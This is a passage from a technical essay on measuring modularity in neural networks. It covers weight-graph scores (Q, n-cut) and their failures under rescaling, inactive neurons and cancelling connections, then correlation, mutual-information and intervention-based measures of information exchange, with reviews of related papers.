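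The scores change. The total weight is now 15.125, and 80% of it still lies inside the tracks. But the first track now has 77% of the total degree, which raises the share of weight expected inside the tracks by chance from 0.5 to 0.64. For the same partition, Q falls from 0.30 to 0.16 and the n-cut rises from 0.40 to 0.56. With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, Q is −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

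Searching for the best partition hides the problem. On the rescaled network, spectral clustering groups both inputs with h₁ and both outputs with h₂, instead of returning the tracks. The n-cut of this partition is 0.41, almost the same as the earlier 0.40, so a researcher who recorded only the score would not see that the modules had changed.

Rescaling can also make a network look more modular. Suppose each hidden neuron receives input only from its own track, with weight 1, but sends connections of weight 1 to both outputs. The tracks have a Q of 0.17. Multiplying the weights into the hidden neurons by 10 and dividing the weights out of them by 10 raises Q to 0.49, nearly the 0.5 of two separate tracks. Both outputs still depend on both inputs exactly as before.

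When Filan and colleagues added a penalty on poor clusterability to training, they realised that training could lower the penalty just by rescaling neurons, and that such changes "do not make the network any more modular in any real sense". They therefore normalized the weights after each training step. They scaled the weights into every hidden neuron, together with its bias, so that their squares summed to 2, then scaled the outgoing weights by the inverse factor to leave the function unchanged. In the worked example, this gives the original and the rescaled network the same two scores, 0.30 and 0.40.

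Normalization deals well with rescaling, and anyone who computes Q or n-cut for a ReLU network should apply it. Filan and colleagues describe it only for the experiment with the penalty. The score still depends on the constant used to normalize. In the network whose hidden neurons feed both outputs, Q is 0.25 if the constant is √2 and 0.17 if it is 1. Filan and colleagues chose √2 because it suits their initialization, a reason unrelated to modularity. Scores from different networks can therefore be compared safely only if they were computed with the same constant.

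#### Biases and inactive neurons

Normalization doesn't account for biases, because the graph omits them. Suppose the inputs in the worked example lie between 0 and 1, and h₂ has a bias of −2. The weighted inputs to h₂ add up to at most 1.25, so its activation is always 0. Both outputs now come from h₁ alone, and y₂ is a quarter of y₁. The network no longer has two tracks in any useful sense, but Q is still 0.30.

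An inactive neuron can also hide modules. We can add a third hidden neuron to the original example, with connections of weight 1 to both inputs and both outputs and a bias so low that it never activates. The outputs don't change, but Q falls from 0.30 to 0.14 if the new neuron joins either track, and the n-cut rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Filan and colleagues leave out neurons that have lost all their weights to pruning, but this neuron has large weights and would stay in the graph.

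Researchers could first run the network on data and delete every neuron that never activates. But the score would then depend on the choice of data, and the method's main convenience is that it needs none. This step would also keep neurons that activate for only one input in a thousand, and their connections would still count in full.

#### Connections that cancel

Because the graph uses absolute values, two connections with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the first track has two identical hidden neurons that both receive x₁ with weight 1 and send it to y₁ with weight 0.5. One also connects to y₂ with weight +1, and the other with weight −1. In the second track, x₂ reaches y₂ through its own hidden neuron, with weights of 1. The two extra contributions to y₂ always cancel, so each output depends only on its own input.

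Removing the cancelling connections raises Q from 0.20 to 0.48 and lowers the n-cut from 0.58 to 0, the correct value for two separate tracks. Neither normalizing the weights nor adding the biases to the graph would affect the cancellation. The connections do have some effect, since forcing just one of the twin neurons to zero would change y₂. But on ordinary inputs, no information about x₁ reaches y₂, and a sum of absolute weights can't reflect that.

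### Problems with the search for the best partition

The difficulties described so far come from turning a neural network into a graph. Others affect graphs of every kind, and network scientists documented most of them between 2004 and 2011.

#### High scores without modules

The best partition of a random network can have a high Q. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered a random network of 200 vertices in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. A random division into seven modules would have about 8 edges inside each module. But there is typically a division with about 36 edges inside each, which gives a Q of about 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy report that people usually regard a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules.

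The chance level depends on the number of edges. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a proof that, over a wide range of densities, the highest Q of a random graph scales as one over the square root of the average number of edges per vertex. Sparse networks therefore get a high Q more easily. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* raises this as a problem for the claim that sparseness causes modularity. Pruning could raise a neural network's Q for the same reason, just as it lowered the n-cut of networks trained on random labels.

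McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing the best partition of a network with random partitions of the same network. The average Q of a random partition is below zero for any graph, so practically every network would count as modular by this test.

Regular structure can also produce high scores. Guimerà and colleagues calculated that a chain of S vertices, each linked to the next, has a Q of about 1 − 2/√S. A chain of 100 vertices therefore scores about 0.8, even though no stretch of it is more tightly connected than any other.

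Neural networks have a similar problem because of their layers. An MLP might have six layers of equal width, with every neuron connected equally strongly to every neuron in the next layer. It has no tracks, and nothing distinguishes one neuron from the others in its layer. If the first three layers form one module and the last three another, four of the five sets of connections lie inside modules, and each module has half of the total degree. Q is then 0.30 and the n-cut is 0.40, the same as for the two parallel tracks in the worked example, even though all the information the network uses has to pass from the first module to the second.

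Layers alone raise Q because its null model allows an edge between any two neurons, including two in the same layer or one in the first layer and one in the last. An MLP can't have such edges, so its weight is always more concentrated than under the null model. The shuffled copies that Filan and colleagues used are a better baseline in this respect, because they have the same layers as the original MLP and so share any score that the layers alone produce. For neural networks, relative clusterability is therefore the more trustworthy of their two measures, though it has the opposite weakness of treating structure that designers built in as chance.

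#### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when a network has modules, other partitions may score almost as well as the best one. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) showed in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that merging two of k equal modules lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 modules. There are also many ways to merge modules. In a string of k modules with single links between neighbours, each of the k − 1 links can either separate two groups or lie inside one, which gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ partitions. With 20 modules there are 524,288, and a network with more links between its modules has even more.

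As a result, the more modules a network has, the harder it is to find the highest-scoring partition. In three real metabolic networks, Good and colleagues found that high-scoring partitions differed in which nodes they placed in the largest modules and in how large the modules were. Different search methods can therefore all report a high Q for the same network and still return different modules.

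The value of Q is much more stable than the partition. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that deleting edges from a graph changes its highest Q by less than twice the fraction of edges deleted. In a network with 40,000 connections, roughly the number left in the pruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues, deleting one connection changes the highest Q by less than 0.00005. But a single edge can determine whether two clusters count as one module or two. Comparing average scores between two training methods is therefore more reliable than identifying and interpreting the modules in one network. To identify modules, Good and colleagues suggest combining information from many high-scoring partitions, for instance by looking for neurons that are nearly always grouped together.

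#### The resolution limit

Maximizing Q merges the ring's clusters into pairs, which is an example of what Fortunato and Barthélemy call the resolution limit. Merging two modules raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the null model's prediction, which is the product of their volumes divided by twice the total edge weight. In a very large network, this prediction can be less than one edge. A single edge between two modules is then enough for a partition with the highest Q to merge them, however dense each one is inside.

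Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate the size below which maximizing Q merges two modules. If the modules have one link to each other and one link each to the rest of the network, the threshold is √(L/2) internal links per module, where L is the number of links in the network. For L = 40,000, this is about 141. Maximizing Q can also merge much larger modules if they have more outside links.

This limit does not always apply to weighted networks. Good and colleagues took a ring of clusters and spread the weight between clusters evenly over all pairs, instead of concentrating it on neighbours. The total weight inside and between clusters stayed the same, but merging any two clusters now lowered Q. A trained network without pruning has small weights almost everywhere, so it probably resembles the evenly spread version, while a heavily pruned network is closer to the ring. Pruning may therefore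 change both how modular a network is and how small a module Q can detect in it.

### Adapting the Louvain algorithm

Most searches for the highest Q use a fast approximate method. A popular one is the Louvain algorithm, which starts with each vertex in its own module. It moves vertices one at a time to the neighbouring module where they raise Q the most, then treats each module as a single vertex and repeats the process. Unlike spectral clustering, it determines the number of modules itself and doesn't need eigenvectors, which are slow to compute for large networks. Soligo and colleagues therefore chose it as their starting point for finding modules in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

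Soligo and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to choose an agent's moves in small grid worlds. During training, they gave each neuron a position, penalised large weights between distant neurons, and let neurons swap places when this shortened important connections. At high penalties, the networks visibly divided into tracks, one for each axis of movement.

The standard Louvain algorithm often failed to find these tracks. It split them into pieces that covered only a few layers, and it tended to group together neurons from different tracks in the first layer of connections, where one input feeds many neurons. Soligo and colleagues attribute both failures to the mismatch between Q's null model and a layered network. A track that runs through every layer has connections only between consecutive layers, so it is less dense than the modules in an ordinary graph.

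They made two changes. First, they ran the algorithm without the input neurons and afterwards added each input to the module it is most strongly connected to. Then they merged adjacent modules as long as this improved a combined score. The score combines the isolation measure described earlier with how well the partition agrees with a second one, derived from correlations between activations. Over all penalty strengths, merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7%. Leaving out the inputs at first raised isolation by another 2.4% but lowered agreement by 1.6%.

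The gains from merging aren't independent evidence that the modules are right, since the procedure accepts a merger only if it raises the sum of these two quantities. A better test is to disable a module and see how the agent's behavior changes. Soligo and colleagues set all of one module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it. In one network this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another it reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. The modified algorithm can therefore find parts with distinct functions when training has already pushed those parts far apart. The networks were tiny, and it is not yet known whether the method also works on networks with less obvious divisions.

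The new score also has one of the old weaknesses. Isolation is a ratio of absolute weights, so rescaling a ReLU neuron changes it. In the worked example, multiplying the weights into h₁ by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 lowers the tracks' average isolation from 0.67 to 0.58. The correlations between neurons don't change, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either activation.

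## Scores computed from activations

A score based on weights can count a connection that never carries a signal. Many researchers therefore measure neurons' activations on data instead, which avoids several problems with weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change its correlations, a neuron that never activates has no correlation with anything, and connections that cancel out don't affect the activations of the neurons they feed into. In the earlier example where a bias keeps the second hidden neuron from activating, the two outputs have a correlation of 1, which a Q computed from the weights doesn't reflect.

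However, these scores depend on the data as well as on the network. They also measure how much two neurons have in common, which can be very different from how much information passes between them.

### Correlation graphs

A correlation graph has an edge between any two neurons whose activations tend to rise and fall together. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and compute the Pearson correlation of each pair of neurons. The correlation is 1 if the two activations, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. Researchers can then use the correlations in place of the weights and search for modules with Q or n-cut as before. Neurons in the same layer can now have edges between them, although no signal passes directly from one to the other.

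Q and n-cut require edge weights of at least 0, so researchers often use the absolute value or the square of the correlation. Two neurons then count as closely related even if one is active only when the other is silent. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a paper on how transformers process rare words, instead keeps the signs. It measures correlations over 1,000 contexts and drops those between −0.1 and 0.1. With 1,000 independent samples, unrelated neurons typically have correlations of about 0.03 in magnitude, so this threshold removes nearly all edges that arise by chance, but also any real ones that are weak. The paper runs the Louvain algorithm 100 times and keeps the partition with the highest Q.

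### Mutual information

Correlation can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. If neuron B is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and neuron C is always B², their correlation is 0, even though B determines C completely. Mutual information covers relationships of any shape. It is the number of bits that observing one variable gives about another:

I(B:C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂ [ P(b,c) / (P(b) P(c)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values b and c. P(b,c) is the probability that the two occur together, and P(b)P(c) is what that probability would be if B and C were independent. Every term would then be 0. For C = B², the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

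The formula also gives the figures mentioned earlier for a neuron that registers only whether its input is positive. If the input is positive with probability p, the neuron receives −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.469 bits for p = 0.9.

The formula needs probabilities, but activations are decimals that almost never repeat exactly. The usual solution is binning, which means sorting each neuron's activations into, say, ten ranges and counting how often each combination occurs. A neuron sorted into ten bins can carry at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so changing the number of bins changes the estimate, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out. More bins also make unrelated neurons appear to share more information. From 1,000 samples, two unrelated neurons appear to share about 0.06 bits with ten bins each, and more than 0.2 bits with twenty.

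The width of the bins also affects the estimated information. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReLU networks in which a few activations were so large that bins of equal width put nearly all the activity into the first bin, which hides differences between inputs. The paper instead adapts the bins to the distribution of the activity. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), bins wider than the gaps between clusters of data points make the estimated information almost zero.

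*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that even perfect bins would not solve. Earlier researchers had reported that the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers falls during training. In a tanh network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, practically every input gives a layer a slightly different set of activations, so the true mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training, whatever the network learns. The binned estimates fell because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and landed in the same bins, so the fall reflected clustering rather than a loss of information.

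Mutual information is even harder to estimate between groups of neurons. Dividing the activations of 20 neurons into ten bins each gives 10²⁰ combinations, so almost every input falls into a different one. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to each neuron, which makes the information finite and meaningful, and built an estimator with a guaranteed accuracy. For one of their plots, the guarantee required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million and checked that more didn't change the result. Mutual information is therefore easy to estimate between two neurons, but measuring modularity mostly requires estimating it between two modules, which takes many more samples.

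### Do the groups respond to the same features?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether groups of neurons found by clustering have anything in common beyond the edges used to group them. For each image classifier, they built one graph from the absolute weights, as in the earlier work on clusterability, and another from squared Spearman correlations between neurons' activations. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so a curved relationship still counts in full if it always rises or always falls. They computed the correlations from each neuron's value before ReLU, because how far that value lies below zero may carry information about the input.

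Hod and colleagues then used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 groups, or 32 for the networks trained on ImageNet. They clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They split any group that spanned several layers and analysed the pieces separately, because different layers tend to represent different things.

One study calls a group of neurons coherent if they respond to the same features of the input. It measured coherence by adjusting an image's pixels to maximize the neurons' total response, counting negative values as positive. A high total suggests that the neurons detect related features, since one image can excite them all. The study repeated the procedure for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. It also measured each group's importance, which is the accuracy lost when the group is disabled.

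Two statistics summarise the comparison. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p, where p is a group's percentile based on its rank among the 20, from 0.025 for the most coherent to 0.975 for the least. Its expected value is 0.98 if the groups are no better than random ones. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's response and μ is the mean response of its random counterparts. It is 1 when x equals μ, and 1.05 means that x is about 10% higher than μ. The table gives both statistics for the clusterings of whole networks.

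| Network and data | Fisher, weights | Effect, weights | Fisher, correlations | Effect, correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.32 | 1.003 | 1.34 | 1.020 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 | 0.998 | 1.09 | 0.933 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 0.871 | 2.34 | 1.327 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 | 1.043 | 1.82 | 1.066 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 | 1.061 | 1.87 | 1.046 |

In most networks, the clustering found a larger number of highly coherent groups than chance would, but the typical group was only slightly better than a random one. On ImageNet the advantage was about 9% to 14%. The one large effect was in the CIFAR-10 networks, where groups from correlations had about twice the response of random groups. Hod and colleagues conclude that weights and correlations work about equally well, although the CIFAR-10 networks are an exception on this measure. Their conclusion is surprising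 because the weights involve no data.

For the same CIFAR-10 networks, the two statistics give conflicting results for the groups found from weights. The Fisher statistic of 1.46 suggests coherence, while the effect measure of 0.871 suggests the opposite. This happens because −ln p is 3.69 for a group that ranks first but falls only to 0.03 for one that ranks last. If half the groups rank first and half rank last, the Fisher statistic is 1.86, even though the groups are on average no more coherent than random ones. Hod and colleagues consider this a positive result because the method still found some unusually coherent groups.

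The effect measure is also lopsided, but in the other direction. A group whose response is twice the random average scores 1.33, and a group with no response scores 0. Their scores average 0.67, even though their mean response equals the random average. An effect measure below 1 is therefore weak evidence that groups are less coherent than chance, especially when the groups vary widely. Studies should report both statistics, and preferably the full distribution of ranks.

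The groups responded to coherent features but showed little sign of specialising in particular classes. Hod and colleagues fed each optimised image to the network and checked whether the network strongly favoured one class. In almost every condition, it did not do so significantly more than for random groups. Specialisation was clearer in MLPs trained on the earlier "halves" task of adding two digits side by side, where almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one side of the image.

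The coherence test is partly circular for groups based on correlations. These groups are made of neurons that respond together, so it isn't surprising that one image can excite them all. Groups based on weights don't have this problem, so their smaller effects are more informative.

Redundant neurons could also produce high coherence, since several copies of one neuron would form a perfectly coherent group without performing a subtask. Hod and colleagues tried to rule this out by training networks without dropout or weight penalties, which should contain fewer copies. But the coherence figures they report for these networks are almost identical to the figures from their test of disabling groups. This looks like a copying error, so redundancy hasn't been ruled out.

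### Similar inputs or similar effects

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes between upstream similarity, which depends on how inputs affect two neurons, and downstream similarity, which depends on how the neurons affect the outputs. If h₁ and h₂ both receive x₁ but send their signals to different outputs, they are identical upstream and unrelated downstream. If they instead receive independent inputs and feed the same output with the same weight, they are unrelated upstream and identical downstream.

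Lange and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- Covariance (upstream) is the size of the tendency of two activations to vary together.
- Input sensitivity (upstream) compares how a small change in each pixel would affect the two neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) compares how a small change in each neuron would affect the outputs.
- The loss Hessian (downstream) is the extent to which one neuron's effect on the error depends on the activation of the other, ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the error.

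They computed each measure with and without normalization, which divides the similarity Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ). Normalized covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. For each of the eight versions, they searched for the partition of a hidden layer with the highest Q. They trained over 300 MLPs on MNIST, most of them with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and some with wider layers or more of them.

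All four of their predictions failed to some degree. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, but it raised Q more than either weight penalty did. The L2 penalty, which they expected to have no effect, also raised Q. The L1 penalty, which they expected to raise Q, had only a weak effect in the small networks. They also expected the eight versions to give similar results, but the results differed.

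Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, but it made the neurons within each cluster near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can replace another that is dropped. This may also explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout makes the weights more clusterable. The effect of dropout relative to that of the penalties was smaller in wide networks and, for upstream measures, even larger in deep ones.

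Copying neurons can raise Q substantially. Suppose a layer has six neurons and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. No partition does better than chance, so the best Q is 0. Now replace each neuron with ten copies and divide each copy's outgoing weights by 10. The network computes exactly the same function in the same way, but putting each set of copies in its own group gives a Q of 0.48. A rise in this score after a change in training may therefore mean only that the network has become more redundant.

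The upstream and downstream clusters had little in common, although measures within each family mostly agreed. Lange and colleagues compared clusters within the same layer of the same network, so only the similarity measure differed. Near-ties between partitions could have caused the mismatch, so they also scored each measure's clusters using the other measure's similarities, but the two families still differed. Training brought the families only slightly closer. Much of the agreement between downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part can't be a sign of learned structure.

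This is evidence against treating "neurons with the same function" as a single idea, at least in small networks. Lange and colleagues concede that recognising digits may not have a modular solution, and that the two kinds of cluster could match better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

They also doubt that Q's null model suits similarities. Random graphs can have any combination of edges, but correlations constrain each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Triangles of strong edges are therefore unavoidable in a correlation graph, and a null model that ignores this can make them look like modules. A more basic problem is that Lange and colleagues clustered each layer separately. Neurons in the same layer of an MLP don't communicate with each other, so these clusters don't fit the idea of a module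 as a place of intense communication.

### Information from a common cause

The AI Safety Camp team illustrated the main objection to these scores with an imaginary network that counts the ducks and the shadows in an image, using a completely separate track for each count. This network should be perfectly modular. But ducks cast shadows, so the two counts tend to rise together, and so do the activations in the two tracks.

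Suppose each track outputs only whether its subject is present. Half the images contain a duck, half contain a shadow, and nine in ten contain both or neither. The mutual information between the tracks is then 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits, even though no signal passes between them. N-cut, despite its faults, would give this network the correct score of 0.

The same thing happens with correlations. In the worked example with track weights of 1 and cross-connections of 0.25, suppose the inputs are positive, independent and equally variable. The two hidden neurons then have a correlation of 0.47. They would have the same correlation without the cross-connections if the inputs themselves had a correlation of 0.47. The neurons' correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the tracks are mixing their signals or the inputs are correlated.

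The data can also hide a connection. If the inputs have a correlation of −0.47, the hidden neurons of the cross-connected network have a correlation of 0.

Researchers could collect images in which ducks and shadows occur independently. This works when they know which features the network uses and can vary them separately. In a large network they usually don't know the features, and finding them is often why they look for modules. Unusual images might also make the network behave differently than it does on normal ones.

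### Why subtracting the input doesn't work

Another apparent solution is to subtract whatever B and C both get from the input A. Information theory has a quantity for this, the three-way information:

I(A:B:C) = I(B:C) − I(B:C|A)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that B and C still share once A is known. Subtracting the three-way information from I(B:C) leaves this term, which should be the part of the shared information that doesn't come from the input.

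In an ordinary network, however, the input determines every activation. Once A is known, B and C are fixed, so neither can provide any further information about the other. I(B:C|A) is therefore always 0, and any two modules would appear to exchange no information.

This answer is wrong whenever one part uses the result of another part's computation. Suppose B computes A/3, and C adds B's result to A. For A = 345,789, B is 115,263 and C is 461,052. C depends on a signal from B, although anyone who knew A could have calculated that signal in advance. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but someone who knows the number and hasn't factored it still learns something when a colleague tells them the factors.

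Any score computed only from activations has this problem. In a second network, B could also compute A/3 while C computes 4A/3 directly from A, without using B. Every activation would be the same in both networks for every input, so no statistic based on recorded activations could distinguish them, even though B sends a signal to C only in the first. Forcing B to 0 when A is 9 does distinguish them, because C drops from 12 to 9 in the first network and stays at 12 in the second.

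Noise partly solves this problem. Suppose each neuron adds its own random noise to its activation, as in the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, where small amounts had almost no effect on accuracy. The input then no longer determines B completely, and C receives B's noise only if it receives B's signal. With equal noise in both neurons, I(B:C|A) is 0.5 bits in the first network and 0 in the second. But if B's activation becomes ten times larger and C gives it a tenth of the weight, the 0.5 bits fall to 0.007, because the same noise is now small compared with the signal. The rescaling problem therefore returns unless the noise grows with the activation. Adding noise also changes the values inside the network, so the method is no longer purely observational.

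### Training groups to share less information

Some researchers use mutual information to produce modules as well as detect them. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) split the neurons of a recurrent network into two equal groups and penalised the mutual information between them during training. They estimated the mutual information with a second neural network, which learns to distinguish real pairs of group activities from shuffled ones. The better it does this, the more information the groups share. In one task, the main network had to store two independent bits, each switched on or off by its own pulses.

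The penalty raised the Q of the correlation graph from −0.02 to 0.30 on average, where two isolated groups of equal size would score 0.5. Q computed from the recurrent weights reached only 0.11. In 10 of 20 runs, the weights showed no clear modular structure. Tomoda and colleagues examined one of these runs and found that one group performed the task alone, while the other produced little but noise. Such a group shares no information with the other, so the network can satisfy the penalty without dividing the task between the groups.

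In a second task, the network had to separate the sum of two chaotic signals. The groups had a correlation-based Q of 0.38 with or without an L2 penalty on the weights, but their weight-based Q was 0.09 with the penalty and 0.01 without it. Networks with equally separate activity can therefore have quite different wiring.

In both tasks, the correlation-based Q also rose earlier in training than the weight-based Q. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in structure. That is possible, but the penalty acts directly on the activity and only indirectly on the weights, so the correlation-based Q would probably rise first even if specialisation did not drive the structural change.

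The method suits these tasks because the two bits, like the two chaotic signals, are independent. On ducks and shadows, it would favor less modular networks. If one group determines the answer about ducks and the other the answer about shadows, the groups must share at least the 0.53 bits of information that the answers share. The penalty could therefore never reach 0 for the perfectly modular network, but it could for a network that computes both answers in one group and leaves the other inactive.

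### Groups of neurons in language models

Researchers now apply similar methods to language models. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules together with a set of text samples. Each module contains some neurons and the texts on which they are most active. The algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to maximise the product of the average activation within modules and a term that keeps the modules from becoming very unequal in size.

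The modules correspond to recognisable topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, programming splits into more specific parts such as debugging and system programming. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 modules, a simple classifier predicted a text's category from the modules' average activity with 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for the best standard clustering method.

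Yu and colleagues describe their modules as decoupled because each group of neurons is active on its own texts and much less active on the others. But the algorithm searches for this pattern, and neither the pattern nor the classifier shows whether the groups exchange signals. Code in the input can activate neurons together even if they don't exchange signals. The result is a useful map of which neurons are active on which topics, but it doesn't show how the model divides up its computation.

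In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made two changes that make the groups reflect neurons' function more closely. Using Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts, they looked for neurons that influence the model's prediction on the same prompts, rather than neurons that are active together. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the log probability of the predicted next word changes with that activation, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt.

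Two neurons that matter for many prompts will often appear together by chance. Each edge therefore measures by how many standard deviations the number of joint appearances exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict, and edges below 8 don't count. This null model is designed for the data at hand, unlike the one Lange and colleagues borrowed from random graphs. Shilov and colleagues then searched for groups at six resolutions, since no single resolution suited every mechanism.

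The other change was to treat the resulting groups only as candidates and test them by switching neurons off on new prompts. For 10.3% of the prompts, some group was both necessary and largely sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer. For 3.3%, this was true of at least twelve layers. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel.

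These tests provide much better evidence of a shared function than activations alone, but they don't show that the members of a group communicate. In the group for "an", removing any one neuron does almost no damage, and Shilov and colleagues describe its members as redundant voters. Six neurons that each push the prediction in the same direction can pass all of these tests without sending each other any signals.

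## Information exchange measured by intervention

Recorded activations can't show whether two modules send each other signals, so in 2022 the AI Safety Camp team proposed measuring information exchange, which is how much one module's signals change what another module does. Their method replaces a module's signals with different ones and measures the response. The published formula gives infinite values even for simple networks, but older work in causal inference shows how to repair it. Deciding which signals to substitute is harder, as is turning exchange between two modules into a score for a whole network.

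### The 2022 formula

Mutual information has an equivalent form that uses P(c|b), the probability of c among the runs in which B happens to be b:

I(B:C) = Σ P(b) P(c|b) log₂ [P(c|b) / P(c)]

The team replaced P(c|b) with P(c|do(B=b)), the probability of c when someone forces B to be b:

Exchange from B to C = Σ P(b) P(c|do(B=b)) log₂ [P(c|do(B=b)) / P(c)]

Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the training data and count how often each value of B and each value of C occurs. This gives P(b) and P(c).
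2. Run the same data again, but on each input force B to a value drawn from P(b), whatever the input is.
3. Count how often each value of C follows each forced value of B. This gives P(c|do(B=b)).
4. Put these probabilities into the formula.

The forced values have the usual mix of signals from B, but they are drawn independently of the input. Even if C has the input, it can't compute from it which signal will arrive, so it has to receive the signal itself.

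The team had no proof that this was the right formula and had checked it only on a thought experiment with a coin toss. They were least sure which distribution to draw the forced values from.

### Three cases with a coin

Suppose the input A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B always equals A. C can copy A directly, with no connection from B, copy B, or compute A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. For each case, the table gives the values in bits of mutual information, the published formula and two repaired versions of the formula.

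| C computes | Mutual information | Published formula | Averaged denominator | Averaged, with A known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no link from B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

The formula works as the team intended in the first two rows. When C copies A, forcing B has no effect on C, so the exchange is 0 even though B and C always agree. When C copies B, forcing B completely determines C.

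In the XOR case, A and B are the same in every normal run, so C is always 0 and P(C=1) is 0. When B is forced, it differs from A half the time, so C is 1 half the time. The formula then divides ½ by 0.

The published formula gives infinity whenever an intervention produces a value of C that doesn't occur in normal runs, which isn't rare. In the earlier division example, B computes A/3 and C adds the result to A. If A is 0, 3, 6 or 9, then C is 0, 4, 8 or 12 in normal runs. Forcing B to 1 when A is 0 makes C equal to 1, which never happens normally, so the formula gives infinity here too.

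The problem comes from comparing forced runs with normal ones. A simple fix is to replace P(c) with the average over the forced runs, Σ P(b′) P(c|do(B=b′)). The score is then always finite and can't exceed the information in B. If the four values of A are equally likely, the division example scores 1.625 bits. If C instead computes 4A/3 directly, without using B, the score is 0, as it should be.

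The averaged denominator still misses the XOR connection. Whether B is forced to 0 or to 1, C is 1 half the time, because A is still a fair coin. Only someone who also knows A can see the effect. The remedy is to calculate the exchange separately for each input and then take the average:

Σ P(a) P(b) P(c|a, do(B=b)) log₂ [P(c|a, do(B=b)) / Σ P(b′) P(c|a, do(B=b′))]

This gives 1 bit for XOR and 2 bits for the division example, which is all the information B has. It is the only version in the table that gives a sensible value in all three cases.

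### Earlier measures of causal influence

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) had already defined a measure with an averaged denominator. It compares the problem to tracing water by putting dye into a river and looking for it downstream. The measure also lets a researcher hold other variables at chosen values while changing B.

Ay and Polani's measure gives 0 bits in the XOR case, even when the researcher holds A fixed. It draws B from the values B takes once A is fixed, so if A is 0, every draw of B is also 0 and nothing varies. To get 1 bit, the researcher must draw B from the overall distribution P(b), even though A is known.

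Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues raised this objection in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012). They also require the strength of a connection to depend only on how the receiver responds to its inputs and how often each combination of inputs occurs. Ay and Polani's measure does not meet this requirement. Suppose A reaches C through an extra neuron that only copies A. Holding that neuron fixed instead of A leaves B free to vary, so the measure rises from 0 to 1 bit, although C receives the same signals as before.

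Janzing and colleagues treat a connection as a wire. They cut it and feed the loose end with values drawn from P(b), then measure how much the behaviour of the system differs from normal. For a connection from B to C, where C also receives A, the strength is:

Σ P(a,b,c) log₂ [P(c|a,b) / Σ P(b′) P(c|a,b′)]

They illustrate the cut with a vaccine that older people ask for more often but that works less well for them. Cutting the connection between asking for the vaccine and receiving it means giving the same total number of doses to people chosen at random.

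The three coin cases score 0, 1 and 1 bit. The measure is nearly the same as the repaired 2022 formula with A known, except that Janzing and colleagues average over combinations of A and B that occur in normal runs, while the repaired formula averages over all combinations that forcing produces.

Janzing and colleagues argue that 1 bit is the right answer even though C never changes, because without the connection from B the XOR gate would not give 0 for both values of A. This seems right for modularity as well, since someone who studied C without B could not explain why it stays at 0.

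#### Signals over time

Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence in recurrent networks, is the information that B's past gives about C's next state beyond what C's own past gives. Ay and Polani describe two units that start in opposite states and copy each other at every step. Both alternate between 0 and 1, as they would if each unit ignored the other and flipped its own state. Transfer entropy is 0 in both systems, although the units exchange signals only in the first.

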